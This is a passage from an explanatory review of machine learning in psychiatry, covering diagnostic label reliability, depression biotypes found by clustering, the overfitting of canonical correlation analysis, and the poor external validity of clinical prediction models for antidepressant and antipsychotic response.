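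A stronger reason for caution about the 72% is that the kappa of 0.28 comes from clinicians who interviewed patients in their usual way, while the German study used structured interviews, which should be more consistent. If the German study's diagnoses had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected accuracy would be only about 64%. Unreliable diagnoses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the study's disappointing result, though they could matter much more in studies that take their labels from routine records.

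The correction also estimates only how the existing classifier would score against better labels. A model *trained* on better labels might learn a better rule, and Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't measure this.

### One diagnosis, 227 combinations of symptoms

Even if clinicians always agreed on a diagnosis, the people who received it would still differ greatly. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 227 meet this requirement.

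Two patients with the same diagnosis can have only one symptom in common, and even that symptom may take opposite forms. Sleeping too little and sleeping too much count as the same symptom, as do losing and gaining weight. One patient may be sad, sleepless and agitated, while another has lost interest in everything and sleeps most of the day.

The diagnosis also covers people at different stages of the illness. About 30% of the patients in the German study had fully recovered by the time it took place. Of all the patients, 44% had at some point met the criteria for another disorder, most often anxiety.

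This variety can hide a real biological difference. Suppose one patient in five has a brain measurement that is a full standard deviation above the average for controls, and the other four are no different from controls. For the one in five, the AUC would be 0.76, which might be worth having. For the whole group it is

0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55

and the measurement looks worthless. This possibility is the main motive for attempts to split depression into biological subtypes.

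The choice of controls can have the opposite effect and make a weak measurement look better than it would in practice. Winter and colleagues excluded controls who had ever had a psychiatric illness. That makes sense for testing whether depression affects the brain at all, but few people without any psychiatric history come to a clinic asking whether they are depressed. The people a psychiatrist finds hard to diagnose have some symptoms of depression, or symptoms that could equally come from anxiety or bipolar disorder.

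The choice of comparison group can change how well a measurement separates patients from other people, as an invented example shows. Suppose that severity of depression follows a bell curve in the population and that a brain measurement has a correlation of 0.2 with it. A study compares the most severe 10% with the healthier half of the population. These groups are 2.55 standard deviations apart in severity, so they differ by 0.2 × 2.55 = 0.51 standard deviations on the brain measurement, and the AUC is 0.64. A clinic then uses the same measurement to distinguish the most severe 10% from the next 20%, who feel low but don't meet the criteria. These groups are only 0.89 standard deviations apart in severity and 0.18 on the measurement, so the AUC falls to 0.55 even though neither the measurement nor the illness has changed.

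### How many people a weak signal needs

Weak signals are hard to find as well as hard to use. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how hard they are to find. The study looked for correlations between brain measurements and scores on cognitive tests or mental health questionnaires in three large datasets, with about 50,000 people in total. Nearly all the correlations were tiny. A correlation only had to exceed about 0.06 to be among the strongest 1%.

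The sample size this demands is easy to estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = (2.8/r)²

people. When *r* is 0.06, that is nearly 2,200. Researchers who test thousands of brain measurements at once must use a stricter significance level, which raises the number further. Correlations reported from a few dozen people are prone to the same inflation as accuracies from small test sets.

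Several groups replied that the title was too pessimistic. In 2023, Tamas Spisak, who devised the confounder test described earlier, and two colleagues argued that the title's claim applies mainly to studies that analyse one brain measurement at a time. A model that combines measurements can pick up a larger effect. Marek and colleagues had found inflated scores for such models too, but Spisak's team showed that proper cross-validation removes the inflation and that many of these models replicate with hundreds of people.

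Ooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that, for scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scanning time per person improved predictions roughly as much as doubling the number of people. Recruiting extra participants costs money, and they estimated that 30-minute scans were on average 22% cheaper than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. The resting scans in the German depression study lasted eight minutes, so longer ones might well have raised its best score.

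*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang et al., 2024) recommends choosing participants who differ more from one another and scanning the same people repeatedly as they change. Both can make an effect larger relative to the noise, although repeated scans need a suitable statistical model. Choosing people from the extremes is an efficient way to find out whether an association exists, but it also made the measurement in the invented example look better than it would be in a clinic. An accuracy from such a sample therefore needs to be checked in ordinary patients.

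A result can replicate reliably and still be too weak to use, so the two sides of this argument are compatible. Winter and colleagues' best single model had a correlation of 0.23 with the diagnosis. Such a model has a balanced accuracy of only 61.5%, but by the formula above, testing it on about 150 people would usually be enough to show that it beats chance.

### Do deep or pretrained models do better?

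Winter and colleagues did not test deep neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than the classifiers they used. This omission may be serious, since *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that deep learning beat standard machine learning in 32 of 35 direct comparisons in brain imaging. However, external validation was rare in the literature it covers. This count also probably favours deep learning, because a team that has designed a new network has more reason to tune it than to tune the simple method it is compared with.

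Independent benchmarks show weaker results. Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) tested several foundation models for functional MRI in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*. Researchers first train a foundation model on a large collection of scans without diagnostic labels, for example by having it fill in hidden parts of a scan. They hope it learns general features of brain activity that a simple classifier can then use to make diagnoses after training on relatively few labelled examples.

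Lane and colleagues compared six existing foundation models and three of their own with a much simpler method, logistic regression on the correlations between 400 brain regions. For autism, the simple method was 59.8% accurate and their own models were 60.4–62.0% accurate. For ADHD, the figures were 57.0% and 56.8–59.2%. None of the models reliably diagnosed more accurately than the simple method, and their ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

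The same models did very well at recognising tasks, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger. Given 16 seconds of brain activity, Lane and colleagues' best model identified which of 21 tasks a person was doing with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the simple method. The model had clearly learned something about brain activity from pretraining, so the poor results for autism and ADHD are more likely to come from small labelled samples, noisy labels or a weak signal than from an inability to extract information from scans.

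Lane and colleagues' test was limited because they kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only the final classifier. Training a whole network on the diagnosis might work better. In *Moving Beyond Functional Connectivity*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that networks designed for time series consistently beat methods based on correlations between regions on five public datasets. They argue that those correlations discard information about how activity changes during a scan. Their results are the best recent evidence against the view that simple methods are good enough, but they were also proposing their own new network.

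Pretraining on more scans may also help. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on up to 63,401 recordings from more than 200 datasets and tested them on 12 tasks, including diagnosing autism and ADHD. Performance generally improved with more training, and larger models gained more from extra data. The models they selected did better on average than other foundation models on datasets not used in the selection. Because this comparison is between foundation models, it leaves open how large their advantage over logistic regression is for a psychiatric diagnosis.

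A shortage of labelled examples may be the main problem for deep networks. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, 2026) compared models on anatomical scans from about 80,000 people. A linear model given 178 measurements of brain regions identified neurological conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy about as well as deep and pretrained networks did. The pretrained networks did better only at estimating age, where the training set had 62,890 people. Their estimates were one to two years closer than the linear model's. Age is also recorded accurately and has a large effect on the brain. Depression is diagnosed less reliably and has a smaller effect on the brain, and the largest depression study described so far had 7,012 participants.

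Larger samples would not necessarily solve the problem. Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI*, used scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. They trained models on 987 people with depression and 3,934 controls, matched for age, sex, ancestry, smoking and body mass index, and tested them on another 2,422 people. A linear model using more than 400,000 voxels had an AUC of 0.57, and a deep network had an AUC of 0.53. When the team retrained the network on four other splits of the data, its predictions were significantly related to depression in only one.

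Jiang and colleagues also estimated the best performance any linear model could achieve with this kind of scan. In their training data, all grey-matter voxels together accounted for 6.1% of the variation in who had depression, which they converted to a maximum AUC of 0.64. A polygenic score alone reached an AUC of 0.65 in participants of European ancestry, and adding the brain model raised the AUC only to 0.66.

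The ceiling is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 6.1% runs from about 1% to 11%. It also applies only to grey matter, and in the German study brain activity at rest was more informative than anatomy. The diagnoses came from hospital records, so some controls may have had depression that no hospital recorded. Better diagnoses could raise the ceiling, while a larger sample of the same kind could only bring a linear model closer to it.

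## Subtypes found by clustering: the dispute over depression biotypes

If depression is several illnesses, a classifier trained to recognise all of them at once may find very little. Some researchers therefore set the diagnosis aside and use clustering, in which an algorithm sorts patients into groups by their measurements. A group defined by biological measurements is called a biotype.

Clusters are harder to check than classifiers. Researchers can compare a classifier's output with each test subject's diagnosis, but nobody knows a patient's true biotype, so they cannot measure a clustering's accuracy this way. Most clustering algorithms also return groups even when the data contain none.

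Suppose an algorithm has to divide 1,000 men into two groups by height, and their heights follow a single bell curve. It will cut near the average. The average heights of the two groups will differ by 1.6 standard deviations, which any significance test will confirm. If the researchers measure everyone again a month later, nearly all the men will fall into the same group as before. The groups will also differ in weight and shoe size. All of this happens even though the algorithm has only divided a continuous range of heights and there are not two types of men.

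The usefulness of the clusters also depends on the choice of measurements. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, point out that groups based on symptoms may not match any biological difference, while groups based on biology alone may reflect something irrelevant, such as brain size. One way to address this is to cluster patients only on brain measurements related to their symptoms.

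### From 33,000 brain connections to four biotypes

The best-known attempt to do this is Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*. The whole study used scans from 1,188 people, but the search for clusters used 220 patients from two sites. All were depressed at the time, and at least two antidepressants had failed to help them. The procedure had four steps:

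1. Measure how strongly activity is correlated between every pair of 258 brain regions, which gives about 33,000 connections per person.
2. Keep the connections that correlate with at least one of 17 symptom ratings.
3. Combine these connections into two scores that track combinations of symptoms.
4. Cluster the patients on the two scores.

The second step kept 178 connections. The published criterion was a correlation with any of 17 symptoms at *p* < 0.005. With 33,000 connections tested, up to about 2,700 could meet that criterion by chance.

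The third step used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Let *X* be the table of connections and *Y* the table of symptoms, with one row per patient in each. CCA looks for a set of weights *a* for the connections and a set *b* for the symptoms that make the two weighted sums, *Xa* and *Yb*, correlate as strongly as possible:

maximise aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a × bᵀΣ_YY b)

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY contain the covariances within each table, and Σ_XY contains those between the tables. The maximum is the canonical correlation. CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

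In one pair, connections between frontal regions and the striatum, which is involved in reward, were correlated with loss of pleasure and slowed movement. In another, connections among regions involved in emotion were correlated with anxiety and insomnia. Drysdale and colleagues report correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 (given as squared values of 0.91 and 0.95), which are extremely high for this field. Marek and colleagues later found that a correlation of 0.06 between a single brain measurement and behaviour can be among the strongest 1%.

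For the fourth step, the team used hierarchical clustering. The algorithm starts with every patient in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. To help choose where to stop, the researchers compared the spread between clusters, *B*, with the spread within them, *W*, for *n* patients in *k* clusters:

CH = [B/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)]

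This is the Calinski–Harabasz index, and it favoured four clusters.

The team then looked at 124 patients who had received five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which applies magnetic pulses to part of the brain. The table shows how many improved, meaning their symptom score fell by more than 25%.

| Biotype | Prominent symptoms | Improved with TMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (83%) |
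| 2 | Fatigue | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 3 | Loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (30%) |

A test that could identify patients in biotype 1 would be valuable, since TMS takes weeks. A classifier using brain connections and biotype predicted improvement with 90% accuracy, compared with 63% for one using symptoms. The first classifier did about as well on 30 further patients. But everyone in the table received TMS, so we can't tell from these figures whether patients in biotype 1 would have improved as much on another treatment.

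Drysdale and colleagues also built classifiers to tell patients in each biotype from healthy controls. These correctly classified 86% of 477 new people, far more than the 62% Winter and colleagues later achieved for depression as a whole. The new controls came from 13 sites and the new patients from only seven, so at least six sites supplied no patients. The team had adjusted the scans for site, but such adjustments can leave traces of site in the data, as the deep network in the ENIGMA data showed.

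When 50 patients had a second scan a few weeks later, 90% were assigned to the same biotype. This is evidence that the scores are fairly stable, but scores can be stable without there being separate types, as with the men's heights.

### The same procedure in 187 people

Dinga and colleagues followed the procedure as closely as they could in 187 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or both, drawn from two Dutch studies. They kept 150 of about 37,700 connections and used 17 questionnaire items that resembled the original symptom ratings. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study, and three clusters scored best on the index.

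CCA can produce correlations this high from noise. It had 167 weights to adjust and only 187 people to fit. For two tables of unrelated random numbers, the largest canonical correlation is close to

√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁))

where c₁ is the number of connections divided by the number of people, and c₂ is the number of symptoms divided by the number of people. This comes to 0.99 for the Dutch study. It is also 0.99 for the original study, with its 178 connections and 220 patients. With ten times as many people as in the Dutch study, it would be 0.37. Dinga and colleagues note that introductory texts recommend 10 to 42 people per variable for CCA, and that the original procedure had about 1.3.

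To measure what chance would produce in their own data, they used a permutation test. They shuffled the symptom ratings among the patients, so that each brain was paired with somebody else's symptoms, then selected connections and ran CCA again. They did this 1,999 times. The usual *p*-value for such a test is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

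For the first canonical correlation, *p* was 0.64, meaning that most of the shuffled datasets gave a correlation at least as high as the real one.

As in the shuffling test for leakage, the team had to select connections again after every shuffle, so that each shuffled dataset had its own best 150. A standard formula that ignores this selection gave a *p*-value below 0.0001 for the overall relationship between connections and symptoms, while the permutation test gave 0.99 for the same statistic.

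Dinga and colleagues also cross-validated the analysis. When they selected connections and fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the people, the two correlations in the remaining tenth averaged only 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out a single person changed the CCA results dramatically and moved people between clusters. The original study had also checked the stability of its clusters, but it resampled patients only after selecting connections and running the CCA, so the check could not detect instability in those two steps.

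The clusters needed a separate test, because the permutation test only asks whether brain and symptoms are related. Dinga and colleagues simulated groups of 187 people from one continuous bell-shaped cloud, with no clusters in it, and ran the same algorithm on each. In the real data, the differences between the three clusters accounted for 54% of the total spread, which sounds impressive. But the simulated clouds scored at least as well 45% of the time. A second measure of separation, the silhouette, gave a *p*-value of 0.19. It compares a person's average distance from their own cluster, *a*, with their average distance from the nearest other cluster, *b*:

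silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the clusters are far apart, and a value near 0 means that they touch or overlap.

The Dutch study was not an exact replication, since only the original study required a current episode and a history of failed treatment. In the Dutch sample, 30% were not actively depressed when scanned, another 34% had only mild symptoms, and a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about severely ill patients. It is much stronger evidence against the procedure, which produced near-perfect correlations and tidy clusters from data in which neither was distinguishable from chance.

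Drysdale and colleagues had some evidence that their results were not all noise. When they assigned biotypes to 92 patients left out of the clustering, each group's symptoms resembled those of the matching cluster. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of a real link between connectivity and symptoms, but such a link does not imply that there are four types. If the chance of responding to TMS changes gradually along the two scores, dividing patients into biotypes loses information. For a patient near a border, a tiny change in the scan could move the predicted chance of response from 80% to 20%.

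### The original team's reply

Members of the original team replied in a preprint, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018), *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*. They argued that the Dutch patients were too varied, since anxiety might have different causes in depression and in panic disorder. They also argued that using four scanners and different preprocessing could have hidden real effects, and that the Dutch team had not directly controlled for scanner differences. The published version of the Dutch study did adjust for site.

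To support the argument about patients, Grosenick and colleagues assembled a similarly mixed group of 184 people. For 10 of 16 symptoms, more individual connections correlated with the symptom than chance would predict, compared with 14 in the original patients, and the effects were smaller. This makes it plausible that the choice of patients mattered, but they did not test it directly by running CCA on the mixed group.

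Grosenick and colleagues' results on the original 220 patients largely confirmed the criticism of the method. They fitted ordinary canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to 90% of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. With 20 connections, the median correlation in the held-out patients was 0.56. As they added connections, it fell towards 0.1, while the correlation in the training patients rose above 0.9. The original study had used 178 connections, close to the number at which CCA performed worst.

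The team's remedy was a ridge penalty, which replaces Σ_XX with Σ_XX + λ_X I and Σ_YY with Σ_YY + λ_Y I in CCA, where *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty discourages large weights that cancel one another out. With 160 connections, the median held-out correlation rose to 0.74. This is probably too high, because the team picked the best of more than 1,000 combinations of settings using the same held-out patients. They acknowledge that measuring prediction properly would require a separate test set.

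Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020) reviewed the exchange in *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression* and suspected that the Dutch study had failed to find a relationship because of the method, more than because its patients were less ill. When noise alone gives a correlation of 0.99, a real relationship can barely raise it further. This is a fair criticism of Dinga and colleagues' test as well as of the original study, since a non-significant result from such an overfitted model gives little evidence about whether a weaker relationship exists.

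Mihalik and colleagues also agreed with the Dutch team's rejoinder that the reply had not shown whether the original scores or clusters could be reproduced. The link with TMS does not show that the clusters are stable. If connectivity is related to the response to TMS, even unstable clusters will differ in how many patients respond, just as arbitrary height groups differ in shoe size.

### A more stable version

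*Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024) is the original group's fullest answer. The group used 328 patients scanned on one machine, added questions on symptoms such as pessimism and irritability, and chose the penalties using nested splits of the data. The correlation for the first pair of scores was 0.91 in training patients and 0.49 in patients held out of both fitting and tuning.

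| Analysis | Patients | First correlation in held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dinga and colleagues, ordinary CCA | 187 | 0.07 |
| Grosenick and colleagues, ordinary CCA, 20 connections | 220 | 0.56 |
| Grosenick and colleagues, penalised CCA, 160 connections | 220 | 0.74 |
| Dunlop and colleagues, penalised CCA, nested splits | 328 | 0.49 |

The last figure is the most trustworthy of the four, although the samples differ. Three pairs of scores passed a permutation test on held-out patients, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.47. The first pair was related to mood and anxiety, the second to loss of pleasure and the third to insomnia. This is decent evidence that connectivity and symptoms are related in patients with treatment-resistant depression. But even at the highest correlation, 0.47, the two scores share 22% of their variance, compared with more than 90% in the 2016 study.

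The evidence for separate types is weaker. Dunlop and colleagues again found four clusters using the first two scores, and the clustering was stronger than in data with shuffled symptoms (*p* = 0.004). They acknowledge that the patients did not fall into "markedly discrete subgroups". They found no significant clustering when they included the third score, which had passed the same tests as the other two. Dinga and colleagues had proposed testing whether data from a single continuous distribution would give clusters just as tight. Dunlop and colleagues instead tested whether clusters were tighter when each patient's brain data was matched with that patient's own symptoms.

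The association between biotype and response to TMS was also weaker in the new study. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the published statistics imply an association of 0.43 between biotype and full response in the original study. In the new study, patients in the two clusters with less loss of pleasure responded better than those in the other two, but the association was only 0.15 among 204 treated patients. The comparison is rough because the later patients received several kinds of stimulation. The continuous score for loss of pleasure also predicted remission, so the clusters may not be needed.

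Some of the 328 patients had been in the original analysis, so Dunlop and colleagues do not call their study a replication. They mention a clinical trial, then under way, that assigns TMS treatments by subtype. That would be a much better test of whether the subtypes are useful.

### Six circuits chosen in advance

Another way to limit overfitting is to start with fewer measurements. Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, used 41 measurements from six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety. They had 801 patients, or about 20 per measurement, and 95% were not taking antidepressants. Some measurements were taken at rest and others during tasks such as looking at emotional faces or withholding a button press. The team calculated how far each measurement was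 from the average in healthy people, then clustered the patients without using their symptoms.

Tozzi and colleagues used Dinga and colleagues' test of whether patients form distinct clusters rather than a continuous distribution, and their six-cluster solution passed (*p* = 0.016). Three sets of resting measurements used in earlier biotype studies, including the connections used by Drysdale and colleagues, did not pass in the same patients. The resting measurements from Tozzi and colleagues' own circuits also did not pass without the task measurements, so choosing circuits from earlier research was not enough by itself to pass the test.

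Clusters can pass the test without being well separated. The average silhouette was 0.065, so a typical patient was only slightly closer to their own cluster than to the next one. Silhouettes tend to be low when there are many measurements, but this result still falls far short of showing six distinct illnesses. A skewed distribution can also differ from a bell-shaped one without containing any subtypes.

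The number of clusters, six, is also uncertain. Every solution with five or more clusters passed the test. The team chose six partly because that solution included a cluster with low activity during the button-press task, as their theory had predicted, but this cluster contained only 15 of the 801 patients. Cluster membership changed little when the researchers left out one person at a time, but when they left out 20% of the patients, agreement with the original clusters averaged 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

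The clustering did not use symptoms, so symptom differences between the clusters are more informative here than in the earlier studies. Most of these differences were small and did not recur when the team split the sample in half or held out one of its four source studies. One difference that did recur was that patients with high activity in the cognitive control circuit scored higher on a questionnaire's anxiety scale, which the study uses to measure "threat dysregulation".

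The differences in treatment response are the least certain finding. Among 250 patients in randomised trials, those with high cognitive control activity did better on the antidepressant venlafaxine than other patients did, and 64% of them responded. Another cluster did better with a behavioural therapy, and a third cluster did worse with it. With six clusters and five treatments there were up to 30 comparisons, so one or two should reach significance by chance, and three did. Nine in ten comparisons involved fewer than ten people, too few to repeat the analysis in split samples. Tozzi and colleagues recommend testing the biotypes in new datasets and then assigning patients to treatments by biotype.

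Other teams have found different numbers of subtypes. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Mingrui Xia of Beijing Normal University and colleagues found two in scans from 1,148 patients with depression. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) found three and, unlike most such studies, found them in two separate datasets. These teams used different algorithms, so their results neither replicate nor refute the original four biotypes. A direct test would apply the weights and cluster boundaries from one study, unchanged, to another study's patients. Mihalik and colleagues noted that even Dinga and colleagues had not checked whether the original brain scores predicted symptoms in the Dutch sample.

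## Whether a model works on new patients elsewhere

External validation means testing a finished model, with its weights and cut-off fixed, on people from a different study, clinic or period. An early attempt with antidepressants gave an encouraging result. In *Cross-trial prediction of treatment outcome in depression* (2016), the citalopram study that Seriès called seminal, Adam Chekroud and colleagues at Yale used data from 1,949 people who had completed treatment in STAR*D, a large American trial. They started with 164 facts that patients could report themselves and trained a classifier on the 25 that best predicted remission. The classifier was right about 65% of the time in cross-validation.

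The team then applied the classifier to patients in a second trial, COMED, which had compared three other treatments:

| Treatment in the second trial | Patients | Accuracy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram and placebo | 151 | 59.6% | 0.043 |
| Escitalopram and bupropion | 134 | 59.7% | 0.023 |
| Venlafaxine and mirtazapine | 140 | 51.4% | 0.53 |

Escitalopram is the active half of citalopram, and Chekroud's team took the model's failure in the third group as a sign that it was specific to "underlying mechanisms". The groups are too small to support that conclusion, because accuracy in the second and third groups differs by 8 points and the standard error of the difference is about 6.

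An accuracy of 60% is weak, but asking the questions costs almost nothing. The TARG blog's *Can a machine learning approach help us predict what specific treatments work* argued that genetic and imaging measures may be of little clinical use because clinicians typically don't have them when they choose a treatment. Philip Corlett, the study's senior author, saw "no reason" why researchers could not also predict suicide or return to work, according to Neuroscience News' *New Depression Model Outperforms Psychiatrists*.

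Later work confirmed that clinical data can predict response to antidepressants to some extent. *Replication of machine learning methods* describes models that predicted treatment-resistant depression in STAR*D with a balanced accuracy of 70–73%. The same methods, applied to a Canadian trial, reached 65% for response and 77% for remission. Because this tested the methods, it does not show whether a model trained on one trial would work in the other.

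### Real patterns that don't travel

A model that has not overfitted can still fail on new patients, because it relies on a real pattern that holds only in the setting where researchers built the model. Statisticians call this poor transportability.

Suppose half the patients in a trial live with their families, who remind them to take their tablets. 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of those who live alone. A model that predicts recovery only for patients living with family has a balanced accuracy of 60%. In a second trial, nurses supervise every dose, so living with family makes no difference and the model's balanced accuracy is 50%. Because the pattern is real in the first trial, neither cross-validation nor a larger sample there, however large, can reveal that the model fails in the second.

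Sometimes a model ranks new patients as well as before, but its cut-off no longer suits them. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width in people who will recover and people who won't, and are 0.7 standard deviations higher on average in those who will. The AUC is 0.69, and a cut-off halfway between the averages gives a balanced accuracy of 64%. If patients in a second trial are more severely ill, and all their scores are 1.5 standard deviations lower, only about one in eight of those who will recover score above the same cut-off. Balanced accuracy drops to 55%, although the AUC is unchanged and a new cut-off would restore the 64%.

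### Five trials of antipsychotics

Four researchers from the antidepressant study helped to run a much harder test eight years later. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia. Martin Paulus, who had argued for pragmatism instead of mechanism, was a co-author.

The five trials had taken place at 194 sites on four continents, and each had randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo. All used the same 30-item symptom scale. Of the 1,962 people enrolled, 1,513 had a rating after four weeks. The main outcome was remission, which means that the core symptoms are at most mild.

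| Trial | Patients | Average symptom score at the start | Remission | Symptoms reduced by at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 103 | 47% | 82% |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 1 | 430 | 92 | 30% | 48% |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 2 | 481 | 93 | 32% | 55% |
| Older adults | 99 | 91 | 24% | 32% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 90 | 32% | 26% |

The researchers used every measurement available for more than 80% of patients. These included age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, and blood and urine tests. They also added terms that let each predictor work differently for patients on a drug and patients on placebo, which brought the total to 217 predictors. They then fitted an elastic net, trying 400 combinations of its two penalty settings, and scored it in four ways:

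| How the researchers scored the model | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to fit it | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with a random forest in place of the elastic net. Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* quotes Chekroud as saying that many such models are "good at predicting the past". The article also wrongly states that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials; the average was 54%.

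Most of the lost accuracy was due to overfitting. The models were 22 points better than chance on their own training data. They lost 12 of those points in cross-validation, on new patients from the same trial, and another six on patients from a different trial. The loss from moving to a new trial may be smaller than six points, because Chekroud and colleagues used the same cross-validation to choose among the 400 settings and to report the score, which probably made the 0.60 a little too high.

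The counts in the last column also need careful interpretation because some test sets were small. Only 24 of the older adults reached remission, so balanced accuracy in that trial has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.58 would usually be hard to distinguish from chance there.

### Three possible reasons for the failure

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials. The share whose symptoms fell by a quarter did range from 26% to 82%. All three successful pairs were among the three trials of adults that excluded the teenage and older groups. Half of the six pairs between these most similar groups therefore beat chance, compared with none of the other 14. This seems to support the explanation, but these trials were also the largest, which makes a model easier to fit and test. The successes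 also did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement, and Chekroud and colleagues concluded that even similarity between trials was little help.

Another possibility is that the trials had not collected enough data, or the right kind. A common check on quantity is events per variable, the number of people with the rarer outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives 10 as the widely adopted minimum and 20 as a more recent recommendation. With 217 predictors, the older adults' trial had 0.1 events per variable and the largest trial had 0.7. Pooling four trials raised the figure only to about 2. A penalty reduces the number of people a model needs, but the 12-point drop in cross-validation suggests the penalty was not enough here.

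It is harder to say whether the data were of the wrong kind. They contained nothing on patients' social circumstances, which had predicted outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis, so nobody can use these trials to test whether that information would have improved the predictions.

Finally, outcomes may depend on context, such as how a trial recruits people or what care it provides. Everyone in a trial shares these conditions, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effects. Training on four trials should have helped, but balanced accuracy stayed at 0.54, perhaps because four contexts are too few to learn from. But the same company originally funded all five trials, and their procedures were similar, so context probably varied less than it does between ordinary clinics. The shortage of data is therefore a better-supported explanation than context.

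### Fewer predictors and more patients

Within months, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) replied in a preprint, *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*. They blamed the "peaking phenomenon", in which a model's performance rises and then falls as researchers add predictors to a small dataset, because the later predictors bring more noise than signal.

Hieronymus and colleagues trained a combination of models on 4,634 patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, using 33 predictors instead of 217. Average balanced accuracy was 0.64, and 0.67 for another 1,463 patients from trials that compared drugs with one another. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the extra patients or the shorter list of predictors mattered more, since both changed at once. But their later experiment with columns of simulated noise suggests that the shorter list helped.

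This is good evidence that predictions about schizophrenia can improve on the 2024 result, although balanced accuracies of 0.64 and 0.67 are still modest.

The five trials also can't show how well models would work with other disorders, longer treatment or richer data. Joshua Gordon, then outgoing director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Psychiatric News that clinical data are a foundation with "missing pieces". He suggested adding inexpensive computer tasks that measure functions such as perception and reward processing. Chekroud doubted that researchers could collect genetic and imaging data from enough people. He compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors don't get too excited about because they know many promising drugs fail later.

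### Models that held up elsewhere

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, tried again with longer treatment and somewhat different data. Two of them had worked on the 2024 study. They used 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41) and 323 Europeans in a first episode of psychosis (average age 26). Everyone took an antipsychotic. The 91 predictors included employment, a test of verbal memory and a timed test of matching symbols to digits. They trained linear SVMs on each group, using nested cross-validation, and tested them on the other.

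| Outcome after three months | Established illness: cross-validation | Same model on first-episode patients | First episode: cross-validation | Same model on established patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| Total symptom score (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

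The remission criteria were the same as in the 2024 study, where balanced accuracy between trials averaged 54%. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because 323 people were enough to train a model that reached 65.7% in the other group. The shorter list of predictors, the cognitive tests, the longer treatment or the absence of a placebo group may have helped.

The successful models may have had an easier task than predicting response to treatment. Remission and total symptom score both describe how ill a person is after three months, and people who start with severe symptoms tend to have more symptoms later, whatever the treatment does. The table of the five trials shows that remission and improvement can differ, since more teenagers were in remission (58) than had improved by at least 25% (47). At least 11 of those in remission had therefore improved by less than 25%.

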